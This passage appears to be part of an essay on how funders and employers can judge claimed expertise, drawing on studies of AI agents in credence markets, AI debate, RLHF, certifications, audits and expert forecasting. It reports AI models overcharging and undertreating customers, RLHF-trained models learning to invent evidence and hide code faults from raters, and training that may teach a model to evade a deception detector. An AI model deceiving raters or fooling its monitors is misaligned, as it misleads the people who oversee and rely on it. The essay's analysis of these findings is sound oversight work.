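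An objective that sounds good can also permit behaviour the buyer dislikes. In Erlei's simulations with AI as both sellers and customers, sellers told to maximise combined earnings treated customers honestly when there were no safeguards. Under liability, they overcharged 92% of the time, because overcharging moves money from the customer to the seller without changing their combined earnings.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had copies of GPT-5.1, a newer model, play all the sellers and customers. In a single round with neither safeguard, the AI customers bought only from sellers told to maximise combined earnings, and those sellers charged so little that they lost money. Over 16 rounds, prices fell, and nearly all customers bought from the fourth round on. But sellers told to maximise their own earnings kept undertreating almost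 everyone who needed the expensive treatment.

The AI customers focused on low prices and ignored what the margins implied about a seller's incentives. Being able to recognise sellers did not reliably help them. When sellers were maximising their own earnings, each group of four customers earned $160 over the 16 rounds without reputation and $55 with it, which was less than the $102 they would have earned by staying out of the market. When sellers had no stated objective, reputation raised customers' earnings from $103 to $184.

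The sellers' instructions mattered far more than the rules of the market. Undertreatment was usually close to 100% when those instructions were selfish or stated no objective, and mostly below 10% when they mentioned fairness or combined earnings. Erlei and Meub contrast this with human markets, where they say verifiability consistently helps, but in the 2011 data it helped only in markets with competition. Newer models may bargain more shrewdly, but a lab that lets an AI agent choose its security contractor should check whether the agent is just picking the lowest price.

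### Dr Fox and the brain scans

All the sellers in these markets knew the right treatment, but an imitator may have only an expert's manner. In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly tested the effect of that manner alone. According to a University of Toronto page, they hired a distinguished-looking actor and introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. They wrote him a lecture on mathematical game theory in medical education, full of double talk, invented words and contradictions, and he delivered it with humour and confidence.

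According to *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, three audiences totalling 55 people, mostly educators and mental health professionals, heard the lecture, asked questions and rated it favourably. They were educated but apparently not specialists in game theory, so their position was much like that of a philanthropist listening to a talk on alignment.

The experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Nobody gave the same audiences a lecture by a real game theorist, so it shows that an imitator can score well but not how much better a genuine expert would have scored. Without that comparison, it is unclear how well a good rating distinguishes experts from imitators. The audiences were also judging a lecture and had not been asked to look for an impostor.

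*Boys and girls, please open your textbooks to page 69*, by ncbi rofl, quotes the abstract of a later experiment that varied content and delivery separately. In it, 207 students each watched one of six lectures, rated it and took a test on the material. Those who had watched an engaging delivery did better on the test. Charm can therefore help an audience learn, but it isn't evidence that what the teacher says is true.

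Technical detail can also mislead people in writing. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate short explanations of psychological findings. Some of the explanations were sound, and others merely restated the finding. Half of them included a sentence about brain scans that added nothing to the logic. Laypeople still preferred sound explanations to empty ones, but the irrelevant sentence made the empty ones much more satisfying. It had a similar effect on students who had taken a neuroscience course, but not on experts.

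This result concerns explanations, but it suggests how the philanthropist could read a proposal. If the detector team writes that its method "reads deception from the model's internal activations", she can cross out that phrase and see whether the rest still explains why the detector would catch a lie. The students' results suggest that a short course in alignment may not protect her much against such phrases.

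### Talking a field and doing it

Specialists can be fooled too, if the imitator has learned enough of their language. Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, began studying physicists who search for gravitational waves in the 1970s. He talked with them for decades but did none of their research. To test how much he had learned, he and his colleagues adapted the imitation game that Alan Turing had proposed for machines. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven questions, which Collins and a second physicist from the field each answered. Nine researchers in the field then read both sets of answers and tried to identify the physicist. *Nature* reported in 2006 that seven could not decide and two chose Collins.

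Collins and his colleague Robert Evans use *interactional expertise* to mean the ability to talk competently about a field without being able to practise it, and *contributory expertise* to mean the ability to do the work. Collins had only the first kind, so he could discuss how a detector responds to a passing wave but could not have built one. The judges' mistake is worrying for anyone who relies on an expert interviewer, because a candidate may answer good questions fluently without being able to do the work.

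The test covered one man and seven written questions that required no calculation. He had spent about thirty years acquiring his fluency, so few imitators could have copied him. In other games, Collins's group found that colour-blind people, who have heard others talk about colour all their lives, could usually pass as people with normal colour vision. People without perfect pitch could not pass as having it, presumably because they had spent much less time around people who do. Passing therefore used to take deep immersion, but an AI model can now draft written answers as easily as it drafts a job application.

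Whether interactional expertise is enough depends on the job. Collins and Evans regard it as real understanding that can equip someone to manage specialists or review their work. The philanthropist might reasonably hire an evaluator who has spent years among alignment researchers without running experiments. The chief executive needs a head of security who can stop an intruder, so he should watch the finalists do some of the work. An interview cannot show him whether they can do it, even if an outstanding security specialist asks the questions.

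### Debates before a lay judge

A judge who cannot check an expert's answer may do better if a second expert argues against it. AI safety researchers have studied this arrangement, called *debate*, as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. In a typical experiment, the judge answers a question about a long story he has not read. Two debaters who have read it argue for different answers. In the comparison condition, called *consultancy*, the judge questions a single adviser, who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

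*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Julian Michael and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Akbir Khan and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. More persuasive debaters also led judges to the truth more often, apparently because persuasive skill helps the side with the evidence more.

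In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on disputed claims about Covid-19 instead of stories. Many judges already had firm opinions on these claims. Judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate between two AI advisers than after hearing from only one. Debate helped people who began with mainstream beliefs more than it helped sceptics.

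In the story experiments, debaters could quote the text and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine, so part of the evidence was exoteric in Goldman's sense. Safety disputes often lack such evidence. Zachary Kenton and colleagues, who used weaker AI models as judges in 2024, found that judges did clearly better with debate than with no help when the debaters had read a text that the judge had not. The results were mixed when the judge lacked skill rather than information, as in mathematics. The philanthropist's position is closer to the mathematics case, because although her two teams may have some data she has not seen, she mostly lacks their skills.

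These experiments also test how well people choose an answer, which is a different task from choosing a person. The researchers assigned the sides, so a debater who lost may have been as able as the winner but had the wrong answer to defend. One side was also always right, whereas both of the philanthropist's teams may be imitators. She would learn more by having each team debate the same outside critic on several questions, including some she already knows the answers to.

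### What training on approval does

Many AI companies train their models partly on human ratings, which makes the kinds of answer people approve of more common. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), examined what happens when the raters cannot easily check the answers. They trained models to answer questions about long texts and to write computer programs, then asked people to judge the results within three to ten minutes.

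The training made people more likely to approve of the models' answers but did not make those answers more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to write programs whose faults were harder to find, though nobody had told them to mislead anyone.

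A change of this size can greatly weaken a signal. Suppose a panel approves 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, giving its approval a diagnostic value of 2. If it starts approving 64% of wrong answers, that value falls to 1.25, even though the panel is no less careful.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found a related trade-off in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), in which almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 AI models. Additional training for persuasiveness increased the models' effect on opinions by up to 51%, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate. The experiment measured changes in opinion, so it does not show how well people can pick out a reliable adviser.

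Grant applicants face a similar pressure. If a funder rewards convincing proposals and never learns which claims were true, she will keep funding the teams that convince her, and those teams may sincerely believe they were funded because their methods work. The raters in Wen's experiment had at most ten minutes for each answer, and a donor who reads a $2 million proposal in an evening may not be much better placed to find its faults.

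## Statistical evidence on exams, licences and certificates

The chief executive's three finalists all hold professional certificates, and any consultancy that wants his business will show him more. These documents come from exams, licences or seals. An *exam* tests what one person knows or can do. A *licence* is the legal permission a person must have to do a job. A *seal* is a mark that an organisation buys to show that it follows certain rules.

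| | What it measures | Who pays | Who loses if it is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exam | One person's answers on one occasion | Usually the candidate | The patient or employer who relied on the result |
| Licence | Whether a worker has met a legal minimum, often of training and exams | The worker, who may pass the cost on to customers | Customers, through bad work or needlessly high prices |
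| Seal | Whether an organisation's rules and practices match a standard, sometimes by its own account | The organisation that displays it | Customers who trusted it |

The issuer is missing from the last column. A bad mistake may damage its reputation, but it usually keeps the fee.

### Exam scores and patients' deaths

The best evidence that an exam can pick out better professionals comes from medicine. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) studied 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, doctors who look after patients on hospital wards. It compared their scores on the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certification exam with what happened to their mostly elderly patients during and after 455,120 hospital stays between 2017 and 2019.

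Within seven days, patients whose doctor had scored in the top quarter were 8.0% less likely to die and 9.3% less likely to be readmitted than patients whose doctor had scored in the bottom quarter. By 30 days the gap in deaths had shrunk to 3.5%, and there was no clear gap in readmissions.

About 3.5% of all the patients died within a week, so an 8% reduction means roughly 3 fewer deaths per 1,000 stays. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small between two doctors by counting deaths, a hospital would need nearly 70,000 patients for each doctor. The doctors in the study averaged 66 patients. The exam score therefore gives a buyer information that one doctor's results could not.

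High scorers might simply work in better hospitals or treat healthier patients. Gray and colleagues therefore compared doctors within the same hospital and adjusted for patients' recorded characteristics and doctors' years of experience. Unrecorded differences could still matter. For example, if hospitals give their sickest patients to the doctors they trust most, the study would understate how much better those doctors are.

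The same study also casts doubt on references. Hospital programmes rate doctors' competence at the end of their training, after supervisors have watched them work for years. Doctors with high overall ratings did no better than doctors with low ones. Their patients' seven-day death rate was 2.7% higher, with a margin of error from 5.2% lower to 10.6% higher. Even the rating for medical knowledge, which is what the exam tests, predicted none of the outcomes. Perhaps supervisors dislike giving low marks to people they know. The philanthropist's two professors may be just as reluctant, and they have probably seen much less of the teams they endorsed.

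ABIM sells the exam and employs the lead author. Its press release, *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (ABIM, 2024), said one can "draw a straight line" from good scores to good outcomes, which is too strong for an observational study with a modest effect. ABIM (2025) then reported a second study, covering more than 4,000 hospitalists and 260,000 hospital stays. Patients of top-quarter doctors were again 8% less likely to die within seven days, a difference of 4.1 deaths per 1,000 stays. The same ABIM researcher was the corresponding author, so the second study is not fully independent of the first.

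In the second study, the doctors took an open-book test of up to 30 questions a quarter. Their scores in 2022 and 2023 were evidently still meaningful, even though they could look things up. If a lab sets an unsupervised open-book test now, the scores may reflect the ability of the candidate's AI model rather than the candidate's own.

Older research comparing doctors with and without a certificate had mixed results. The 2013 review *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* describes a study by Chen and colleagues of 101,251 heart-attack patients. Certified doctors were more likely to give the recommended drugs, but their patients were no less likely to die. Norcini and colleagues, who also studied heart attacks, found lower death rates among certified doctors' patients. A certificate shows only whether someone passed, so it could easily predict less than the score does. Lizzeri's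 model gives one reason a certifier might prefer to publish only that.

A professional's results also depend on where they work. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, a 2025 study of American medical licensing exams, attributed 5% of the variation in patients' risk of death to differences between doctors and 12% to differences between hospitals. If security is similar, a finalist's years without incident at a well-known firm may reflect the firm more than the finalist.

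This evidence carries over best to fields where many questions have settled answers. Medicine has thousands of such questions, many of them settled by trials of treatments, and computer security has a fair number. Alignment has settled answers about how models work and how people train them, but few about how to make a very capable model safe. An exam could therefore expose a claimant who doesn't understand the basics, but it could not show that someone will get the unsolved problems right, which is part of genuine expertise.

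### Licences for home repairs

American states license many home-repair trades to different standards, so economists can compare strict rules with lax ones. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, used records from a large website where customers post jobs and professionals bid for them. The site showed customers whether it had verified a professional's licence. Customers responded more to reviews than to a verified licence, and there was some evidence that they treated one as a substitute for the other.

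Customers may have been right to care so little about licensing. The study's 2020 working paper reports that stricter licensing was associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with higher customer satisfaction, as measured by ratings and by whether customers used the site again.

Customer satisfaction is a poor measure of the quality of a credence good, though. A homeowner can see whether the electrician was punctual and the lights come on, but not whether the wiring behind the wall will start a fire in ten years. The study is good evidence that strict licensing did not improve what customers notice, but ratings can't test the usual argument for licensing, which is that it prevents failures customers don't notice.

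Licensing also keeps people out. Blair and Fisher, in *Does Occupational Licensing Reduce Value Creation on Digital Platforms?* (2022), examined 21 million observations from another home-services marketplace. They used two natural experiments, in which the rules varied for reasons outside the marketplace's control, and found that licensing lowered the rate at which professionals accepted jobs.

Alignment research doesn't require a licence, but a funder who considers only applicants with doctorates imposes a similar restriction. She should expect fewer applicants in exchange for whatever she can learn from the doctorate. This may be a bad trade in a young field, where some capable people have never had a reason to get one.

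### Seals on websites

In the 2000s many websites displayed a badge from TRUSTe, which certified their privacy practices for a fee of up to $7,999 a year. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, asked whether sites with the badge deserved more trust than sites without it.

Edelman measured trustworthiness with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited and tested websites. The software entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages each address received. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on isolated virtual computers and scanned for spyware. For about half a million popular sites, he compared the results with the membership lists of TRUSTe and of a stricter rival, the BBBOnLine privacy seal.

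| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share | Diagnostic value of the seal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% | 0.45 |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% | |
| With the BBBOnLine seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.4 |
| Without the BBBOnLine seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% | |

The last column is calculated from Edelman's counts and treats trustworthy sites as the genuine ones. A value below 1 means the seal should have lowered a visitor's trust. About 95% of the sites with the TRUSTe seal were still trustworthy, because most websites are. But a visitor who preferred sites with the seal was more than twice as likely to reach an untrustworthy one.

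Edelman's explanation is *adverse selection*, in which the people most eager to accept an offer are those whom others least want to accept it. Suppose a seal costs $8,000. A well-known shop gains only $5,000 in extra sales from it, because customers already trust the shop. A site that sells its visitors' addresses gains $20,000, because few people would enter their addresses without the seal. If the certifier barely checks, only the site that sells addresses will buy the seal. This reverses Spence's condition, because the signal is worth more to the imitator and costs no more.

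TRUSTe seems to have checked very little, relying largely on sites' own descriptions of what they did and on users' complaints. Edelman counted 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and TRUSTe had concluded that none required a site to change anything. Giving a single email address to Maxmoolah, a certified site that offered "free" gifts, brought 485 messages a week.

A worthless seal can keep its appeal for years before customers catch on. Trustworthy companies founded TRUSTe, partly in the hope of avoiding government regulation, and less scrupulous sites joined later. None of its 28 members in January 1998 failed SiteAdvisor's later tests, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman had to assume that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them, so the trend is only approximate. An AI safety badge that starts with a few respected labs could also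 attract less scrupulous ones later, and its first holders would then be a poor guide to its later ones.

TRUSTe (2006) replied to an early version of the study that its process was rigorous, saying that 12% of applicants never earned the seal and every successful site had to make changes first. That is a reasonable defence of the process, but it does not answer Edelman's comparison. A certifier can reject 12% of applicants and still certify many bad sites if bad sites are much more likely to apply.

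A better objection is that Edelman judged TRUSTe by standards it had not set. Its rules restricted neither heavy mailing nor software downloads, so a site could send hundreds of messages a week and keep the seal. But Edelman thought that ordinary users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. He also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The result held when he controlled for a site's popularity, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which had more ways to fail.

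The evidence for the stricter seal is weaker than it looks in the table. BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in detail and had only 3 bad members, but 4 more would have eliminated its advantage. Edelman's regressions found no statistically significant benefit after allowing for other differences between sites. Careful checking was also slow. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and later closed the programme to new ones.

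### Certificates for security staff

The finalists' certificates are awarded for passing exams, so the medical evidence gives some reason to take the certificates seriously. The best-known ones test different things. The CISSP is largely a written exam on the principles and management of security, and candidates need several years of experience. OSCP candidates spend about a day breaking into computers on a practice network and then write a report. CREST, a British non-profit, examines people who test companies' defences by attacking them.

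No published study appears to show that people with any of these certificates suffer fewer breaches or find more flaws than people without them. Such a study would be hard to do because companies hide breaches or never discover them, and the companies that attract the most attackers may also hire the most certified staff. The OSCP looks like the best of the three for judging whether someone can break into a system, because its exam requires candidates to do so. That judgement is based on the exam's content rather than on results for people who hold the certificate, and a head of security also has to build defences and persuade colleagues to use them.

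The chief executive could ask for scores, but he may not get far, since people who pass the CISSP learn only that they passed.

An exam also depends on keeping its questions secret. In August 2020 CREST learned that somebody had posted files about two of its practical exams on Dropbox and GitHub. According to PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal* (2021), CREST considered 25 of the hundreds of files a problem. Some reportedly contained exam notes and training material from NCC Group, a large security consultancy. CREST held the company "vicariously responsible" for the employees involved.

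NCC Group (2021) accepted the requirements CREST imposed, but stressed that the conduct dated from about 2012 to 2014 and that the independent investigator had found no evidence that the company knew of it or that any of its candidates gained an unfair advantage. Vumetric's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021) recounts that CREST kept the investigator's full report confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check these findings. The case establishes that exam material leaked, but not that anyone passed because of it.

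A leak can make even a good exam much less informative. Suppose 90% of genuine experts and 10% of imitators pass, so a pass has a diagnostic value of 9. If leaked notes raise the imitators' pass rate to 45%, the value drops to 2. A buyer who relies on a practical exam should ask how often the examiners replace the tasks.

### Audits of a company's security

Consultancies and software suppliers often show customers a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant reports on a company's *controls*, the rules and mechanisms meant to protect its systems and data. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and an independent auditor checks that the company conforms to it. In both cases, the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Neither audit measures whether a capable attacker could get in, although the controls under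 review may include hiring testers to attempt a break-in.

The strongest evidence that audits can prevent breaches comes from a different kind of audit, in which accountants check a public company's financial statements and test the computer systems behind them. The American audit regulator inspects these accountants and sometimes finds their computer testing deficient. *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches* (Lisa Yao Liu, 2025) found that when auditors improved their testing after such a finding, their clients were significantly less likely to suffer a breach. These auditors improved because of the inspection, not because one client had become more or less secure.

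That result is encouraging about careful auditing, but it gives a buyer no reason to trust every audit equally. Liu compared better testing with worse, and a buyer can't tell from a certificate which kind was done.

Much of the research on ISO/IEC 27001 measures share prices instead of breaches, and it has found rises, falls and no reaction. *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) found that share prices fell when companies in an international sample became certified. Shoraka (2011), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Economic Value of Information Security Management System*, found no reaction, and found that investors responded to breaches in the same way whether or not the company had a certificate. Even a consistent result would be of limited use, because investors are outsiders who can't see a company's security either.

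A student thesis by Pandey compares certified and uncertified organisations in a sample of 40 large ones, all of which had been breached. Because the sample leaves out organisations that were not breached, it cannot show how often certified ones avoid a breach.

In March 2026, a former client accused Delve, a start-up that sold software for passing such audits quickly, of rubber-stamping. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), the client, writing as "DeepDelver", alleged that Delve generated fake compliance reports and used auditors that were shells for dubious certification firms abroad. Delve's founders denied this and called it a "coordinated smear campaign". According to Inc.'s *The Delve scandal*, the company said that independent licensed auditors issued the final reports and attributed the similarities between them to standard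 templates. The accuser is anonymous, and the press coverage cites no official finding that the allegations are true.

LiteLLM, whose software connects developers to more than 100 AI models, was one of the companies caught up in the dispute. It said on its website that it had a SOC 2 report and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, and Delve had reportedly handled the certification. TechInformed reports that on 24 March somebody published two poisoned versions of LiteLLM's software, designed to steal passwords and keys. They stayed up for about 40 minutes and were discovered because a bug in the malicious code caused a crash. The attackers had got in through a compromised security scanner maintained by another company, so LiteLLM might have suffered the same breach even if its audit had been flawless.

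The AICPA, the accountants' own professional body, provides better evidence of a general problem. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), which does not mention Delve, warns that some audit firms rely too heavily on outside software, and that their audits of different companies may have identical risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures. Reading one file often won't reveal this, so the AICPA now advises the accountants who review such firms to compare several audits, often about five, where the risk looks high.

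The chief executive can do a rough version himself. If two of his suppliers used the same auditor, he can compare their reports for identical passages in sections that should be specific to each company. Some shared wording is normal, but the same list of risks for two different businesses would be a bad sign, and he can spot it without security training. Finding no copied passages proves much less, particularly now that an AI model can reword a report in seconds.

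### Certificates for AI

Certificates that mention AI are newer, and most of them do not assess whether a model is safe. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor checks that the organisation has a policy, has made people responsible for it, assesses risks and reviews its own performance. Sensiba, an audit firm, describes the standard as covering high-level governance. The standard sets no pass mark for a model's behaviour, so a lab could meet it in full and still release a model that deceives its users.

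In 2025, ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security managers, introduced a credential called Advanced in AI Security Management. The exam is for people who already hold an established security certificate, and it covers governance, risk and technical controls for AI. Passing it could show that a finalist for head of security has studied the subject, but the exam does not require candidates to defend a model's weights against an attack.

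The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, also from 2025, sets out a plan for a group of interested organisations to draw up a code of ethics and a description of the skills needed by people who check AI systems for others. These might later become the basis for professional certification. If certification follows, its value will depend on whether the examiners can tell good evaluators from bad, and they will need questions with settled answers to do that.

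Another scheme, AIUC-1, comes closer to testing what an AI system does. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company designed it for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to Schellman, an audit firm that works with the company, certification involves thousands of attempts to make the agent misbehave, modelled on real incidents, with new tests every quarter. KPMG obtained a certificate for an agent that interviews its staff about their expertise. A KPMG executive told CFO Dive that the certificate was "evidence of rigor" but did not eliminate risk. Passing is meaningful evidence about the kinds of failure in the tests, but weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen before or about an agent that can tell when it is being tested.

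No published study appears to link ISO/IEC 42001, the ISACA credential, the British plan or AIUC-1 to fewer accidents or safer models, probably because they are too new. For now, a buyer has to judge each by what it tests, and none tests whether someone can do alignment research.

AIUC-1 may be the first to produce the missing evidence, because the company behind it also insures AI agents. If the company insures an agent it has certified, it loses money when the agent fails, so it has a reason to be careful that TRUSTe never had. This incentive is strongest for common, affordable losses, such as an agent leaking customers' data, and weak for a catastrophe too large for any insurer to pay. The company's claims records could eventually show whether agents that did well in the tests later caused less harm. The AICPA is piloting an AI certificate with the same company and expects a full launch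 in early 2027, Journal of Accountancy reports, so useful numbers are probably some years away.

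## Statistical evidence on track records and peer reputation

People who claim expertise but can't rely on certificates usually point to their experience and reputation. The chief executive's finalists have years of experience, and professors speak well of both alignment teams. Psychologists have measured how well experience and reputation predict performance, and found that it depends heavily on the kind of work.

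### Where experience produces skill

Daniel Kahneman studied errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were often right. They spent several years working out when to trust an experienced professional's intuition, and were surprised to find that they mostly agreed. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* sets two conditions. The work must be regular enough that certain cues reliably go with certain outcomes, and the professional must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback.

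Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, although at first they could not explain how. Stock traders fail the first condition, because if public information could predict that a share would rise, its price would already have risen.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, which gave them the disease and made his intuitions seem correct.

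A confident manner doesn't reveal whether somebody has had good feedback. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a study that asked IT specialists and undergraduates to estimate numbers about IT and give a range they were 90% sure contained each answer. The specialists' estimates were better, but their ranges were narrower. Both groups' ranges contained the right answer less than half the time.

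Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, compared occupations in which researchers had found real expertise with occupations in which experienced people did badly.

| Performance of experienced people | Occupations |
| --- | --- |
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
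| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks and poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

People in the first row mostly judge things and make similar judgements repeatedly, while those in the second row mostly judge how other people will behave. Like personnel selectors and admissions officers, funders and lab leaders choose among applicants, so they should distrust their own feeling that they can pick the best ones.

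Kahneman and Klein think the mixed pattern in the last row is the normal one. For instance, an auditor may be very good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. A buyer therefore needs to ask whether a claimant has had good feedback on the particular task, because he may have learned other skills during his years in the field.

### Six tasks in AI safety

No study appears to have tested whether AI safety work meets the two conditions, so the judgments below are inferences from how people do the work.

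| Task | Is it regular? | Is feedback quick and clear? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breaking into a computer system | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping intruders out | Partly, since attackers change their methods | No, since a theft can go unnoticed |
| Finding a fault that a colleague planted in an AI model | Mostly | Yes |
| Making a much more capable future model safe | Unknown | No |
| Forecasting AI progress over the next year | Fairly | Yes |
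| Forecasting AI progress over several decades | Doubtful | No |

Security testing meets the conditions best. A given flaw in a program behaves the same way every time, and a tester knows within days or weeks whether she got in. Someone who has attacked hundreds of systems has probably learned a great deal. But the chief executive is hiring a defender. Defenders get much worse feedback, and a finalist's skill at attack covers only part of the job.

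Alignment research is split in a similar way. A researcher who looks for planted faults quickly learns whether they were right, and should improve with practice. Nobody has had practice with models far more capable than today's, and a new generation of models can make old experience less useful. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters whose experience had not prepared them for a skyscraper with unexpectedly damaged heat shielding.

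An alignment team can also end up in the typhoid doctor's position. Suppose it keeps retraining a model until its deception detector stops raising alarms. The training may have taught the model to be honest, or to deceive in ways the detector misses. In the second case, the training has stopped the alarms without making the model honest, but the lack of alarms would still seem to show that the training worked.

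Larrick and Feiler add that people can learn from others' experience. Medical students start with what earlier doctors learned from thousands of patients. An alignment researcher can likewise borrow from statistics and computer security, which improves her chances on a new problem, though those lessons may not apply.

### Famous political experts

The best-known study of reputation and accuracy concerns politics. Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts often disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. He wondered what "expert" could mean if they differed so much. He recruited some 280 people whose work involved political or economic forecasting, collected about 28,000 predictions from them, and waited to see whether the predictions came true.

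*Expert Political judgment*, an online summary of Philip Tetlock's book, describes how experts estimated the likelihood of three possible outcomes for each question, such as a government losing, keeping or increasing its strength at the next election. They barely did better than someone who gave every outcome a one-in-three chance. They beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but experts with more years of experience were no more accurate than other experts.

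Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner discussed the findings in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011). The average expert did slightly worse than a simple rule that always predicted more of the same. Gardner and Tetlock judged that an attentive reader of good newspapers could forecast about as well as anyone, and that the further value of doctorates, professorships and Nobel Prizes was "disconcertingly close to zero".

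Style of thinking did affect accuracy. Experts whom Tetlock called *hedgehogs* applied one big idea to everything and were very sure of themselves. *Foxes* drew on many ideas and changed their minds more readily. When events surprised them, foxes shifted their beliefs by 59% of the amount that Bayes' theorem required, and hedgehogs by only 19%. Hedgehogs did clearly worse than random guessing, while foxes beat it and sometimes beat the more-of-the-same rule, though not by a wide margin.

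But hedgehogs got more attention. Tetlock's *The problem with punditry* reports on ten-year forecasts made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave an average chance of 65% to rosy scenarios that happened 15% of the time. Pessimists did worse, giving 70% to bleak scenarios that happened 12% of the time. The media rarely punished either group for being wrong.

Funders and lab leaders shouldn't treat fame as proof of incompetence. *Expert political judgment* (Tetlock, 2006) reports a correlation of only 0.28 between balanced thinking and keeping out of the limelight, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The link between fame and accuracy may be weaker still. But the result is a good reason to give no credit for conference invitations.

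Kahneman and Klein instead conclude from the study that long-term political forecasting is impossible, so no credential could have identified people who were good at it. If they are right, Tetlock's results apply to sweeping predictions about AI and society, but not to tasks that people can learn. Tetlock still saw a use for the experts he studied. He told an interviewer in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that they were very good at asking insightful questions and sketching options.

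### Scientists who rate one another

A fairer way to test reputation is to ask specialists about facts in their own field. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) did this with 123 people working in medicine, ecology, and animal and plant health, at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. Participants briefly described their training and experience, then privately rated themselves and one another from 0 to 10 on how well they would do in a test. The test had five to ten questions, based on sources such as unpublished experimental results.

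People's ratings of themselves correlated at 0.85 with their colleagues' ratings of them. The agreement was strong even in workshops where most people had just met and had heard each other speak for about a minute. Status also rose with years of experience. In a field with as many newcomers as AI safety, people could likewise form a shared opinion of someone in minutes from a CV.

Status was a poor guide to accuracy. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.39 in one workshop, where better-regarded people tended to be more accurate, to −0.22 in another, where they tended to be less accurate. None of the six correlations was statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues concluded that the only way to find the accurate people was to test them.

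That conclusion is a little too strong. The workshops had only 13 to 25 people, so a correlation had to exceed about 0.4 in the largest and 0.55 in the smallest to be statistically significant, and there were too few questions to measure accuracy precisely. Four of the six correlations were positive, meaning that people with higher status tended to be more accurate. The average correlation, weighted by workshop size, is about 0.2. If that is the true figure, about 56% of people with above-average status are also above average in accuracy, and high status has a diagnostic value of about 1.3.

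Nearly everyone in the workshops had relevant training, so the study shows how badly professionals rank one another but didn't test whether they could spot an impostor. Most also had little prior opportunity to see one another answer such questions. Klein, by contrast, relied on peers' opinions to find expert fire captains because firefighters had watched one another at real fires. The philanthropist can ask her two professors whether they have worked alongside the team or only read its papers.

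Burgman and colleagues then let participants discuss the questions and answer again in private. Average accuracy improved in all six workshops. The group's average answer was usually at least as good as its best-regarded member's, and often much better. Larrick and Feiler recommend a similar method for anyone who has only weak evidence about who the experts are. They suggest picking about five promising people and averaging their answers. The philanthropist could ask five researchers what share of a model's lies the detector would catch, and use the average instead of looking for the single best adviser.

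### Forecasts of AI progress

AI forecasters now have scored track records. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with events. The general public and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. The leaders of AI companies came closest, though they were slightly too optimistic. Advances they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

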